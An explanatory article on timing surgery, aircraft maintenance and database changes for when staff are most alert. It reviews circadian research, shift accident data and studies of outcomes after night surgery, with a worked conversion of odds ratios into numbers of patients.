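# Timing high-risk operations for when people are most alert

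## How alertness changes over a day and which operations depend on it

Timing high-risk work for alertness means scheduling dangerous, hard-to-undo jobs for when the people involved will be most awake. Hospitals face this choice with surgery, airlines with maintenance, and companies with changes to live computer systems. It also comes up when software deletes something automatically and a person has to approve the deletion or clean up afterward. Most of the evidence comes from sleep laboratories and shift workers' accident records.

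When a patient reaches hospital in the evening with an inflamed gallbladder, the surgeon can remove it at 02:00 or put the patient first on the morning list at 09:00. An engineer who has to change the structure of a shop's order database can do it at 02:00, when few customers are buying, or at 09:00, when many are. In both cases the staff would be rested at 09:00, but the inflammation may get worse overnight, and a database fault at 09:00 would affect more customers.

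An operation is high-risk if a mistake in it could do serious harm, even if mistakes are rare. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. An operation can be high-risk without being irreversible, such as changing a hospital's network settings, which an engineer can usually restore. It can also be irreversible but harmless, such as shredding old parking receipts. Engineers who change a database have two tools that surgeons lack: maintenance windows, which are periods a company sets aside in advance for changes that may interrupt a system, and rollback, which returns the system to its last working version after a bad change. Rollback restores the old program, but deleted rows come back only if somebody kept a copy. Orders that customers have placed since the change may also not fit the old database structure, so a change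 that an engineer could reverse in a minute at 02:10 may be nearly irreversible by 09:00.

### What sets alertness

Alertness depends on the body clock, the hours since waking, sleep lost on earlier nights, and sleep inertia, which is the grogginess and poor performance just after waking. The body clock raises and lowers the drive to stay awake on a cycle of about 24 hours, whether or not the person has slept. The pressure to sleep builds from waking until the person goes to bed. For most of the day, these two effects roughly cancel out. After midnight, the body clock no longer offsets this pressure, which is still building, and alertness falls quickly.

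Researchers usually measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test, a deliberately dull reaction-time task. *The impact of breaking up prolonged sitting on glucose metabolism* describes the common ten-minute form, in which a person watches a small screen and responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. The test measures whether someone is paying attention, but not surgical skill or the ability to diagnose a database failure.

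Researchers use a method called forced desynchrony to separate the effect of the body clock from that of hours awake. Volunteers live in a laboratory on "days" much longer or shorter than 24 hours. The body clock cannot follow this schedule, so it drifts out of step with their bedtimes, and researchers can test people who have just got up when their body clock is at midnight. In one such experiment, reported in *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, lapses of attention increased with hours awake and with each successive cycle, and also varied with the phase of the body clock. The younger volunteers lapsed more than the older ones at 3, 7, 11 and 15 hours awake, which may matter when assigning night shifts to the youngest staff.

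In people kept awake all night, alertness depends on the body clock as well as on lost sleep. Volunteers in *Associating EEG functional networks and the effect of sleep deprivation* performed steadily until about five hours after their levels of melatonin, a hormone the brain releases in the evening, began to rise. Their reactions then became slower and more erratic. About 21 hours after the rise began, they partly recovered without having slept, because the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly at that point. For a person whose melatonin starts to rise at 21:00, the decline begins around 02:00 and the partial recovery comes around 18:00 the next day.

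Alertness varies much less within a normal waking day than when people stay up into the night. In *The effect of a dynamic lighting schedule on neurobehavioral performance*, 16 crew members on a 45-day simulated space mission reacted faster three hours after waking than one hour after, and faster at 15 hours than at 17, but no two time points differed reliably in lapses. In *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?*, one group lapsed on 7.4% of signals in the morning and 11.4% in the evening, while another lapsed on 11.5% and 11.2%. Schedulers probably gain little by choosing between 10:00 and 15:00.

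CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential aviation safety reports, cites Dawson and Reid (1997) for the best-known comparison between sleep loss and alcohol: 17 hours awake can impair performance about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and 24 hours about as much as 0.10%. A surgeon who got up at 07:00 and starts a gallbladder operation at 02:00 has been awake for 19 hours. The comparison is based on test performance, though, and a surgeon in the middle of an operation has much stronger reasons to stay awake than a volunteer in front of a screen.

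Sleep lost on earlier nights adds to this, and the roster causes much of the loss. *Working hours and health* describes a field study in which workers slept about 5.5 hours around night shifts and early-morning starts, and over two hours longer around afternoon and day work. In *Personal and work factors that predict fatigue-related errors in aircraft maintenance engineering*, Signal, van den Berg and Mulrine report that 22% of the maintenance staff surveyed said they had made an error through tiredness in the past month. In some groups, sleeping less than 6.5 hours raised the odds of such an error fivefold, and sleeping more than 7.5 hours nearly halved them. Staff judged for themselves whether tiredness had caused an error, so the fivefold figure may partly reflect that short sleepers are readier to blame tiredness.

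Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, affects people who work on call. It is worst on waking and usually clears within 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, though some studies have found effects for up to two hours. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* lists what makes it worse: waking during the body clock's trough, waking from deep sleep, and already being short of sleep. A phone call at 04:00 can easily combine all three. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, volunteers who did nothing special to wake themselves up after a recovery night had 2.0 more lapses at five minutes than at 55 minutes, and still had 1.3 more at 20 minutes. An engineer who reads an alert in bed and types a command two minutes later is working when sleep inertia is near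 its worst.

### Whose peak it is

People who sleep from about 23:00 to 07:00 tend to be most alert from mid-morning to around noon and again in the early evening, with a small dip after lunch. Their circadian low, the hours when the body clock makes alertness lowest, runs from roughly 02:00 to 06:00. Researchers define this period differently, and some count only 03:00 to 05:00.

These hours depend on a person's body clock and only loosely on the time of day. On the pattern above, if someone naturally sleeps late and their melatonin starts to rise at midnight, their alertness would begin to fall at about 05:00 and reach its evening high at about 21:00. For that person, a 09:00 start comes early in the biological day. In *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction*, 43 young adults took the vigilance test two hours after waking from a short night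 and averaged 4.3 lapses, with a range from 0 to 21. The 16 who had no lapses had fallen asleep at about the same time as the 16 who had four or more, but their body clocks ran earlier. The two groups did not differ reliably on a questionnaire about whether they were morning or evening people, so asking staff may not be enough to identify those whose body clocks run late.

Folkard, Lombardi and Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Circadian Rhythm in the Risk of Occupational Injuries and Accidents*, note that only a minority of people on permanent night shifts adjust their body clocks to the schedule. Even a nurse or technician who has worked nights for years will usually be least alert at around 04:00. When work can be done remotely, a better option is to assign it to someone in a time zone where it is daytime. At 02:00 in a London winter it is 11:00 in Tokyo, so an engineer there can change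 the London database in the middle of a normal morning. Surgery such as gallbladder removal can't be reassigned this way because it needs staff on site.

### Accidents by shift

Accident records are messier than laboratory measurements of lapses, but they are closer to what a scheduler cares about. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, reviewed them and concluded that night work may compromise both safety and productivity, and that safety declines over successive nights, with longer hours on duty and with longer stretches between breaks. Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours*, pooled five studies, with seven sets of data and about 12,500 injuries and accidents from coal mines, a metal plant, a paint maker and engineering works. Compared with the morning shift, risk was 15.2% higher on the afternoon shift and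 27.9% higher on the night shift. The night shift was worse than the morning shift in all seven sets, by between 20% and 36%. Risk also rose over successive nights, and was 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first.

Only five studies remained from a search with over 1,500 hits because raw comparisons between shifts are misleading. Factories often schedule long, safe production runs at night, when fewer people are there to be injured. Reporting also differs between day and night. At one engineering company, Folkard and Lombardi found far fewer recorded injuries at night. A female nurse at the site clinic treated the mostly male workforce by day, but at night the clinic was closed and security guards gave first aid, and the men seem to have reported fewer of their minor injuries. Confounding can also exaggerate the risk at night. When Folkard and colleagues fitted daily curves to the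 data, the curves from records covering all 24 hours varied more than three times as much as those from the better-matched shift comparisons. Poor light and longer hours awake, among other factors, may have inflated the night figures.

All three accident curves that Folkard and colleagues fitted peaked at about midnight, although accidents should peak between 03:00 and 05:00 if tiredness drove them. During the night shift, risk rose by about 20% from the first hour to the second, then fell almost steadily until morning, apart from a small rise between 03:00 and 04:00. Work quotas might explain part of this, since people slow down once they have met their quota. The researchers do not resolve the discrepancy, and they warn that models based on alertness may be of limited value in predicting injuries. The evidence for avoiding high-risk work throughout the night is therefore stronger than the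 evidence that 04:00 is worse than midnight.

Hospital workers do not fit the pattern neatly either. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared hospital employees with themselves on other days and found no extra injuries during night shifts. The odds ratio (the odds of an injury in one condition divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference) was 0.98 for night shifts and 1.33 for the shift after a night shift. That would make the morning after a night on duty a poor time for risky work, even at 09:00. All of these studies counted injuries to the workers themselves, which are only a rough proxy for harm to a patient or loss of a shop's orders.

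### Slips and errors of judgement

Alan Hobbs, Ann Williamson and Hans Van Dongen (2010) studied errors made during aircraft maintenance. They asked Australian airline maintenance staff to report incidents anonymously, and sorted the errors by type and hour. Hobbs gives the results in *MX Fatigue Focus* (2010), a US Federal Aviation Administration newsletter on fatigue among mechanics. Of several hundred errors, nearly all minor and quickly corrected, about 60% were absent-minded, such as dropping a wrench or forgetting to put back an oil cap. The rest were mistakes of thinking, such as misreading a diagram and rigging the flight controls wrongly. After the researchers adjusted for the number of people at work each hour, the absent-minded errors followed a daily rhythm with a peak between 02:00 and 03:00. The mistakes of thinking showed no clear rhythm.

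Hobbs rejects the conclusion that working at night harms routine work but not hard thinking. Hobbs notes that there may have been too few mistakes for a pattern to show, and that the results do not make the night shift a good time for complex tasks. The study also relied on what people chose to report, so it leaves out slips that nobody noticed.

Official advice has tended to focus on complex tasks. Hobbs, Avers and Hiles (2011) report in *Fatigue Risk Management in Aviation Maintenance* that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority tells maintenance staff to keep such tasks out of the circadian low. Their own list of tasks most open to tired errors includes monotonous work, inspection, familiar jobs that people do almost automatically, tasks that depend on remembering to do something later, tasks in the dark, and tasks where a wrong result is not immediately obvious. A Canadian study they cite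 adds troubleshooting, testing and job planning. They also distinguish how likely a tired person is to get a task wrong from how much harm the error would cause. Checking the expiry dates on life jackets scores high on likelihood and lower on harm, while looking for fatigue cracks in an engine part in a dark room scores high on both.

Both opening cases contain many routine steps that depend on attention, such as counting swabs before closing the patient or checking that a command window is connected to the test database and not the live one. An engineer can be right about what the change should do and still run it in the wrong window.

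### Doing, noticing and repairing

People have to carry out an operation, notice if something has gone wrong, and repair any damage. These tasks require alertness at different times, and choosing a start time determines only when the first one happens.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a case from 1983 in which a maintenance mistake led to engine failures hours later. At 01:30, two mechanics began the routine job of replacing the magnetic chip detectors, plugs that catch metal particles in the oil, on all three engines of an Eastern Airlines jet. The new plugs lacked their rubber O-ring seals. The mechanics ran each engine on its starter for about ten seconds to check for leaks and saw none. Later that day, as the jet descended towards Nassau with 172 people on board, the crew saw a low oil pressure warning, shut down one engine and turned back towards Miami. The other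 two engines then failed. At about 4,000 feet, the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and landed with it.

The hour may have had little to do with the error. The mechanics assumed that parts with a serviceable tag were complete, they worked by feel with only a tug's headlights for light, and the airline had already had 12 similar incidents in 20 months. The case does show a delay between making an error and noticing it, and that delay can be much longer. In 2003 an Air Midwest aircraft crashed on its tenth flight after a night check in which mechanics had set its elevator cables wrongly. A Japan Airlines 747 with a bad repair went through more than 12,000 flights and six major inspections before it crashed. One remedy that Hobbs and colleagues pass on is to have rested staff check any work done between 03:00 and 06:00, so that the work can stay at night while the check happens at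 a better hour.

After gallbladder surgery, bleeding or a bile leak may appear at any time over the following day or longer, and whichever nurse is on the ward has to notice it. If the operation starts at 09:00, the surgeon is rested and the first night of monitoring comes some 12 hours after the operation. Starting at 02:00 puts the first hours of monitoring inside the circadian low. After a database change, users are often the ones who notice a fault. If the engineer makes the change at 02:00, a fault that appears only under heavy use may stay hidden until customers arrive at 09:00. By then, an engineer who got up at 07:00 the previous day and stayed on to watch has been awake for 26 hours. One who went to bed at 03:30 has had at most five and a half hours' sleep and may have to begin the repair within minutes of waking.

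## What happens to patients operated on at night

The evidence for patients is more direct than the records of staff injuries in the previous section, because hospitals usually record when an operation began and whether the patient survived. A 2020 meta-analysis pooled the results of 40 observational studies covering 2,957,065 adults. The studies compared deaths after night or after-hours surgery with deaths after daytime surgery, and the researchers did not choose when each patient had surgery.

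Patients who had surgery at night died more often. Across the 38 studies with raw figures, the odds of dying were 47% higher at night (an odds ratio of 1.47). Only 18 studies had adjusted estimates, which use a statistical model to estimate what the odds ratio would be if the day and night patients had been equally old, equally ill and so on. Pooling those gave an odds ratio of 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.06 to 1.28. Most of the raw difference seems to come from night patients being sicker and having harder operations, though the 18 studies are not the same set as the 38.

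The analysts rated the certainty of the result as low. They judged 12 of the 40 studies to be of poor quality, mainly because the day and night groups were not comparable. About two-thirds of the variation between the adjusted estimates was more than chance would produce, so the average of 1.16 could include some operations with no added risk at night and others with a large one. The results varied too much for the analysts to work out whether the added risk differed between urgent and planned surgery.

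The main difficulty in comparing night and daytime operations is case mix, meaning how ill the patients in each group are. Patients who go to theatre at 04:00 often could not wait until 09:00. For example, *Nonelective surgery at night and in-hospital mortality* (van Zaane, van Klei and colleagues, 2015) covered 11,290 urgent and emergency operations from a single week in April 2011, in hospitals across 28 European countries. It counted an operation as night surgery if the anaesthetic began between 00:01 and 08:00. In-hospital mortality was 5.3% for daytime patients, 6.0% for evening patients and 8.3% for night patients. Mortality was highest, at 19.1%, when the anaesthetic began between 04:00 and 04:59, and the raw odds of death in that hour were more than six times the reference level. That hour is in the middle of the circadian low, so someone looking only at the hourly chart, without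 considering how ill the patients were, would probably blame tiredness.

The night patients were also sicker. Anaesthetists had put 12.6% of them in the two most severe of five grades of illness, compared with 8.5% of the daytime patients. After van Zaane and colleagues adjusted for age, illness grade, cirrhosis, and the urgency and severity of the operation, the odds ratio for night fell from 1.62 to 1.20 and the hourly differences stopped being statistically significant. They reported finding no relationship with the time of day. But the confidence interval for the 1.20 runs from 0.90 to 1.60, and only 60 of the night patients died, so the data are as consistent with the meta-analysis's 1.16 as with no added risk at night.

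### Planned operations

Elective operations are scheduled in advance, so if they also go worse at night, the urgency of the patients' conditions is unlikely to be the reason. *Effect of time of day on outcomes in elective surgery* (Meewisse, Gribnau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies with 798,914 patients. Six compared deaths after evening or night surgery with those after daytime surgery. Three of these, with 611,230 patients, found higher mortality later in the day, with odds ratios from 1.35 to 3.98. The other three, with 142,355 patients, found no difference.

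The data lean towards worse outcomes after night surgery, but Meewisse and colleagues graded the quality of the evidence as low. Nearly all the studies looked back at old records, some did not correct for how ill the patients were, and they divided the day in different ways. The 3.98 estimate has a confidence interval from 1.54 to 10.30, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Few hospitals would choose 22:00 for a planned operation, so patients operated on then may differ from others in ways that nobody recorded. Patient Safety Solutions' *Night-Time Surgery* (2020), a newsletter article, points out that many night operations are elective cases that staff scheduled late or pushed back. It describes a study of more than 300,000 patients in two hospital networks, 8% of whom had night surgery, but "night" began at about 17:00, when few surgeons are at their circadian low.

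Meewisse and colleagues found no difference between morning and afternoon surgery in four studies, but these had only 3,277 patients between them, too few to detect a modest difference in deaths. *Time of Day of Cardiac Surgery and Postoperative Outcomes in the UK* (Kitchen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) covered 24,068 heart surgery patients. The predicted risk of cardiovascular death was highest, at 3.7%, for operations starting between 10:00 and 11:59, when most staff should be close to their best.

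Deaths are rare after planned surgery, so some researchers count what goes wrong during the operation. Cortegiani, Gregoretti and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association between night-time surgery and occurrence of intraoperative adverse events*, using the LAS VEGAS dataset, which covers one week of records from 146 hospitals in 29 countries. All the patients had a general anaesthetic and a machine to help them breathe. The researchers counted an operation as night-time if the anaesthetic began between 20:00 and 07:59, which applied to 555 of the 9,861 patients. Of these, 74% were having elective surgery. Some may have been the first case on an early morning list, since a 07:30 start counts as night.

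At least one of seven listed events happened to 43.6% of night patients and 34.1% of daytime patients. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.44 (1.09 to 1.90). Most of the difference came from blood pressure, which stayed below 90 mmHg for three minutes or longer in 33.3% of night patients and 26.2% of daytime patients. Anaesthetists gave drugs to raise it to 31.8% of night patients and 21.9% of daytime patients. Low blood oxygen was also more common at night (6.1% against 3.8%), while new heart rhythm disturbances were about equally rare (0.7% and 0.6%). Anaesthetists expect to see and treat these events, and most of the patients come to no lasting harm.

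Cortegiani and colleagues then matched 380 night patients with 757 similar daytime patients. Adverse events during surgery were still more common at night (43.7% against 36.8%). Rates of lung complications after the operation were not reliably different (13.8% and 11.8%). Neither were death rates, although in the raw data 1.5% of night patients had died within 28 days, against 0.6% of daytime patients. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the extra adverse events at night made patients more likely to die.

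Anaesthetists gave muscle relaxants to 84% of patients both by day and by night, but they gave the drug that reverses the relaxant to 34% by day and 26% at night. Patients who still had some paralysis at the end of the operation had nearly four times the odds of a lung complication. Cortegiani and colleagues had no data on the staff's experience or how long they had been on duty, so we can't tell from these records whether tired people skipped the step or judged it unnecessary.

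Trials that randomly assign the hour of surgery would deal with case mix properly, but they are rare. *The effect of unilateral inguinal hernia surgery performed at different times* is one such trial, in patients having groin hernias repaired. Patients operated on at night slept worse afterwards and scored lower on a recovery questionnaire, while the daytime patients' sleep had recovered faster by the third day. Hernia repair seldom causes serious harm, so the trial is more relevant to patients' comfort than to their safety.

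### Bleeding on the brain's surface, and broken hips

Two recent studies, each of one type of operation, seem to disagree, but they are more useful read together because each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

*Nighttime surgery increases complication risk in chronic subdural hematoma* (Clementsson, Buwaider and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,860 operations at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm between 2006 and 2023, 709 of them at night. Night meant a start between 00:00 and 07:59 on weekdays, and up to 08:59 at weekends and on holidays. The patients, whose median age was 76, had blood that had slowly collected between the brain and its covering. The surgeon usually drills a hole in the skull under local anaesthetic, washes the blood out and leaves a drain in for 24 hours. The operation takes about half an hour.

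Case mix is less of a problem here than in most of this literature because the hospital has no daytime theatre set aside for emergency brain surgery, so staff often postpone stable patients' operations until night when more urgent cases fill the day. Day and night patients had the same median age, the same median score for other illnesses and the same median level of consciousness, and residents did 73% of the operations in both groups. However, the blood had pushed the brain a little further to one side in the night patients, by a median of 8 mm against 7 mm, which may mean they were slightly worse off.

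Within 30 days, 5.2% of the night patients had a moderate or severe complication, compared with 3.6% of the other patients. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was just significant after adjustment for other illnesses and level of consciousness (odds ratio 1.58, 1.04 to 2.37). Among all the patients, the most common of these complications was a pocket of pus beneath the brain's covering. More of the night patients also needed a second operation because the blood came back (13% compared with 10%), but that difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors.

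The result is fragile because it rests on about 12 extra complications over 18 years. The 709 night patients had 37, and at the daytime rate they would have had about 25. The result also depends on which hours count as night. Clementsson and colleagues tried two other definitions, 23:00 to 06:00 and 20:00 to 07:59, and the difference was not significant under either. They take this as support for their own definition, which follows the hospital's shifts. The longer window might well hide a real effect, since it adds four evening hours when staff are still fairly alert. The lack of a significant difference in the shorter window is harder to explain, because that window covers almost the whole circadian low. However, it leaves out the last two hours of the shift, and in their model the risk was highest near the end of the shift.

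Earlier studies of the same operation found better results at night or no difference. *Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas* uses data from the FINISH trial, which did not assign patients to a time of surgery, to compare 99 patients who had surgery between 23:00 and 06:00 with 490 who had it at other times. After six months, 94% of the night patients were doing well, against 86% of the others, and 2% had complications from the procedure, against 8%. Night surgery probably doesn't protect people. More likely, the night patients were healthier or the difference arose by chance, and chance may also explain the worse results for night patients in Stockholm. Clementsson and colleagues also cite a study of 263 patients that found no difference when night was counted from 20:00 to 08:00.

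*After-hours hip fracture surgery* (Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues, 2026) included far more patients. It used the Norwegian Hip Fracture Register, to which surgeons report after each operation, and covered 98,607 people aged 65 or over who had surgery between 2005 and 2023. Daytime ran from 08:00 to 16:00, evening from 16:00 to 22:00 and night from 22:00 to 08:00. Of the 11,036 night operations, 65% began before midnight. An operation at 23:00 counts as night in this study but as day in the main analysis from Stockholm.

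Within a year, 4.9% of the daytime patients and 6.0% of the night patients needed another operation, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The adjusted hazard rate ratio for night was 1.01 (0.92 to 1.12). This ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups and is interpreted much like an odds ratio. Surgeons reported complications during 2.9% of operations in all three periods. Within 30 days, 7.8% of the night patients had died, compared with 9.6% of the daytime patients, and the adjusted ratio was 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98).

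Boutera and colleagues attribute the lower mortality at night to healthier patients rather than to the timing of surgery. Anaesthetists placed 5.7% of night patients in the two sickest grades, compared with 10% of day patients. More of the night patients had a fracture in which the bone had not shifted (20% against 11%), and surgeons more often fixed the bone with screws, which is simpler than replacing half the joint. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the register records, and the only measure of general illness is the anaesthetist's grade. If sicker patients tend to wait for the day team for unrecorded reasons, night surgery will look safer than it is.

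The lack of extra reoperations is more convincing because the night surgeons were less experienced. Where the register recorded experience, surgeons with under three years' experience performed 25% of night operations, against 11% by day. The study is also big enough to rule out a large increase in risk. If only the 35% of night patients whose operations began after midnight faced extra risk, and that risk was as large as the one found in Stockholm, the ratio for the whole night group would be about 1.2, which is above the top of the Norwegian interval.

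Reoperation after a hip fracture and infection after brain surgery are different outcomes, and Boutera and colleagues suspect that surgeons under-report complications to the register. They also had to leave out patients who received a total hip replacement, because the register for those operations does not record the time of day. This omission may matter because a Swedish register study they discuss found higher mortality after out-of-hours surgery specifically among patients who had all or half of the hip joint replaced.

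In Norway, the share of hip fracture operations done at night fell from 22% in 2005 to 7.1% in 2023. Many hospitals opened daytime theatres reserved for emergencies, and since 2010 most patients who had surgery within 24 hours had it during the day. As a result, 42% of the night operations in the study date from 2005 to 2009, when surgeons used screws more often, so the night figures reflect older practice more than the daytime figures do. Boutera and colleagues still do not recommend night as the preferred time, because of its cost and because disturbed sleep may cause confusion in old people. They accept it for healthier patients who would get to theatre sooner that way. The later section on which operations can wait until morning covers the harm done by waiting.

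### From an odds ratio to a number of patients

Readers need to know the daytime risk to understand what an odds ratio of 1.58 means for patients. The ratio is easy to misread as "58% of patients" or "58 more in every hundred".

The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In Stockholm, 77 of the 2,151 daytime patients had a complication and 2,074 did not, so the daytime odds were 77 divided by 2,074, or 0.0371. Multiplying by the adjusted odds ratio of 1.58 gives night odds of 0.0587. To turn odds back into a risk, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.0587 divided by 1.0587 is 0.055, or 5.5%. In one line, with p for the daytime risk and OR for the odds ratio:

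night risk = (OR × p) ÷ (1 − p + OR × p)

The risk rises from 3.6% to 5.5%, or one extra complication for every 51 patients treated at night. Clementsson and colleagues give a slightly smaller effect, one for every 63 patients, because they use the raw difference of 1.6 percentage points instead of the adjusted ratio. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratio itself. Its confidence interval runs from 1.04, which would mean one extra complication for about every 725 night operations, to 2.37, which would mean one for every 22. A hospital manager would treat those two results very differently, and the study can't show which is closer to the truth.

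The conversion is approximate because an adjusted ratio applies to patients who are alike, while the daytime risk is an average over patients who are not. An odds ratio is close to a simple multiplier of risk only when the event is rare. Complications were rare in Stockholm, where 5.5% is about 1.55 times 3.6%. Events during surgery were common in LAS VEGAS, so multiplying the daytime rate of 34.1% by 1.44 would give a night rate of 49%, whereas the conversion gives 42.7%.

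The table uses the same method for the other large studies, with a slight change for the Norwegian figures because they are hazard rate ratios. For those, the chance of avoiding the event at night is the chance of avoiding it by day, raised to the power of the ratio.

| Study | Outcome | Daytime risk | Adjusted ratio for night | Change per 1,000 night operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clementsson and colleagues | Moderate or severe complication within 30 days | 3.6% | 1.58 (1.04 to 2.37) | 20 more (1 to 45 more) |
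| van Zaane and colleagues | Death in hospital after urgent surgery | 5.3% | 1.20 (0.90 to 1.60) | 10 more (5 fewer to 29 more) |
| Cortegiani and colleagues | Any listed event during surgery | 34.1% | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.90) | 86 more (20 to 155 more) |
| Boutera and colleagues | Reoperation within a year | 4.9% | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.12) | Under 1 more (4 fewer to 6 more) |
| Boutera and colleagues | Death within 30 days | 9.6% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) | 8 fewer (15 to 2 fewer) |

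The largest number in the last column is for the least serious outcome. An extra 86 patients per 1,000 having an event such as low blood pressure, which the anaesthetist then corrects, is probably less harmful than an extra 20 having a moderate or severe complication after brain surgery.

### Which operations carry a night penalty

Removing an inflamed appendix is the best-studied of the common emergency operations, and the results are mostly reassuring. In 15 studies comparing night with day surgery in 33,596 patients, the pooled odds ratio for complications after surgery at night was 0.93 (0.87 to 1.00), and there was no reliable difference in second operations or readmissions. Deaths were too rare for a useful comparison, with an interval from 0.37 to 7.88. However, surgeons who began with keyhole surgery were more likely to have to convert to open surgery at night, with an odds ratio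 of 1.92 (1.12 to 3.29) in six studies. Conversion leaves a larger wound, but in these studies it did not bring longer stays or more complications overall. Tired surgeons may not be the cause, because appendicitis was also slightly more often complicated in night patients, at 30% against 27.6% overall in German data on 855,694 operations. Clementsson and colleagues cite several studies of other operations in which surgeons also converted more often out of hours.

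Gallbladder removal seems no more dangerous at night than during the day when researchers compare similar patients. In *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, a study of Swiss hospitals, complications followed 12% of night operations and 6.1% of daytime ones overall. In matched pairs of patients, the complication rates were similar, and 0.73% died in each group.

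For broken bones other than hips, the evidence is less clear. *Does the time of day in orthopedic trauma surgery affect mortality* covers more than 30,000 Swiss operations, in which surgery in the afternoon or at night predicted death in hospital. Most of the night operations were emergencies, whereas about 60% of the morning ones were planned, and more experienced surgeons did most of those. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the analysis adjusted for these differences. In *Nighttime intramedullary nailing of femoral fractures is not associated with worse outcomes*, surgeons fixed broken thigh bones with a metal rod, and the night patients did no worse than the others, but there were only 46 of them. If 5% of such patients normally had a given complication, one would expect two or three cases in the night group, and even a doubling of the risk could easily go unnoticed.

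Small studies can also overstate the risk of night surgery. *A Case-Control Study of Hip Fracture Surgery Timing and Mortality* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 8.91 for death within 90 days after night surgery. That figure is based on 12 deaths, nine of them among the night patients, and the study counted surgery from 16:00 onward as night surgery. In the Norwegian register, which includes 40,916 evening operations, patients operated on between 16:00 and 22:00 died at almost the same rate as daytime patients. An effect as large as the small study found should show up in a sample that size, so the small study is much more likely to be wrong than the register.

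Worse outcomes are clearest in other kinds of surgery. In *Impact of the period of the day on all-cause mortality*, 478 patients had urgent or emergency operations on their arteries. After adjustment, patients operated on in the afternoon or at night died within 30 days at 2.43 times the rate of morning patients (1.54 to 3.83). The study grouped 14:00 starts with 03:00 starts, so it does not show the effect of night surgery alone. Cortegiani and colleagues also cite a study of women in labour, in which anaesthetists placing an epidural at night were more likely to accidentally puncture the membrane around the spinal cord. Placing an epidural is a skilled manual task with little room for error, and the women had not been selected for being gravely ill.

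On present evidence, outcomes of hip fracture surgery, appendix removal and gallbladder removal are generally no worse at night once researchers adjust for case mix, except that more appendix operations are converted to open surgery. Outcomes of draining blood from the brain's surface were worse at night in one of three studies. Mortality was higher in the evening or at night in three of six studies of mixed planned surgery, and higher from the afternoon onwards for urgent artery surgery. The next section examines how much of this is due to tired staff.

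Across all operations, the best single figure for deaths is still the meta-analysis's adjusted odds ratio of 1.16. The number of extra deaths this implies depends heavily on how dangerous the operation is to begin with. Among the urgent European patients, 5.3% died after daytime surgery, so the ratio would mean about one extra death for every 125 night operations. In the Swiss gallbladder study, 0.56% of daytime patients died, so it would mean about one extra death for every 1,100 night operations.

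## How much of the night risk comes from tiredness

After researchers adjust for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying are about 16% higher after night surgery, and tired staff are only one possible reason. Hospitals would need a different remedy for each cause. If night patients are sicker in ways that nobody recorded, moving their operations to 09:00 will not help. If the staff are tired, a hospital could bring in a rested team at 02:00. If too few people are on duty, it would have to hire more or wait for the day shift. And if patients' bodies cope worse with surgery at night, even a fully staffed, rested team would get worse results at 02:00 than during the day.

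### Sicker patients

*Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, a Swiss study of gallbladder surgery, illustrates how much case mix can distort a comparison. It counted operations between 19:00 and 06:00 as night surgery. The raw complication rates were 12% at night and 6.1% by day, but the patients were very different. Among the night patients, 85% had come in as emergencies and 49% had gallstones with acute inflammation, compared with 34% and 23% of the daytime patients.

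The researchers then paired each night patient, where they could, with a daytime patient who matched on age, sex, diagnosis, illness grade, type of admission, type of operation and surgeon's rank. In the 274 pairs, complications followed 9.9% of the night operations and 8.4% of the daytime ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matching had narrowed the gap from six percentage points to one and a half. The matched daytime patients also had more complications than daytime patients in general (8.4% against 6.1%), so a large part of the night patients' extra risk had nothing to do with the hour.

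Night could still add risk despite the result from the matched pairs. The pairs contain 27 complications at night and 23 by day, an odds ratio of about 1.2 with a rough interval from 0.7 to 2.1, so the data are still compatible with a doubling of the odds. They also include only 28% of the night patients, and none of those in the two sickest grades. When the researchers instead kept all 11,459 patients and adjusted statistically, the odds of a complication were 35% higher at night (odds ratio 1.35, interval 1.04 to 1.74).

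Matching can also remove some of the harm that researchers want to measure. Senior surgeons did 38% of the daytime operations but 23% of the night ones, and surgeons switched from keyhole to open surgery in 30% of night operations and 11% of daytime ones. If tired or junior surgeons switch more often, and switching leads to complications, matching patients on whether their surgeon switched leaves that harm out of the comparison.

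Adjusting for case mix removed about two-thirds of the extra odds of death at night, both in the meta-analysis and in the European study by van Zaane and colleagues. Case mix probably explains more than that, because hospitals don't record everything that makes a patient a poor risk. In Norway, though, the healthier hip patients had surgery at night, so the bias there made night surgery look safer. The remaining third includes the effects of tiredness and all other causes.

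### Surgeons who worked the night before

Surgeons who treat patients overnight often have planned operations the next day. Researchers can therefore compare each surgeon's results after a night's work with that surgeon's results on other days, which keeps differences in skill between surgeons from affecting the comparison.

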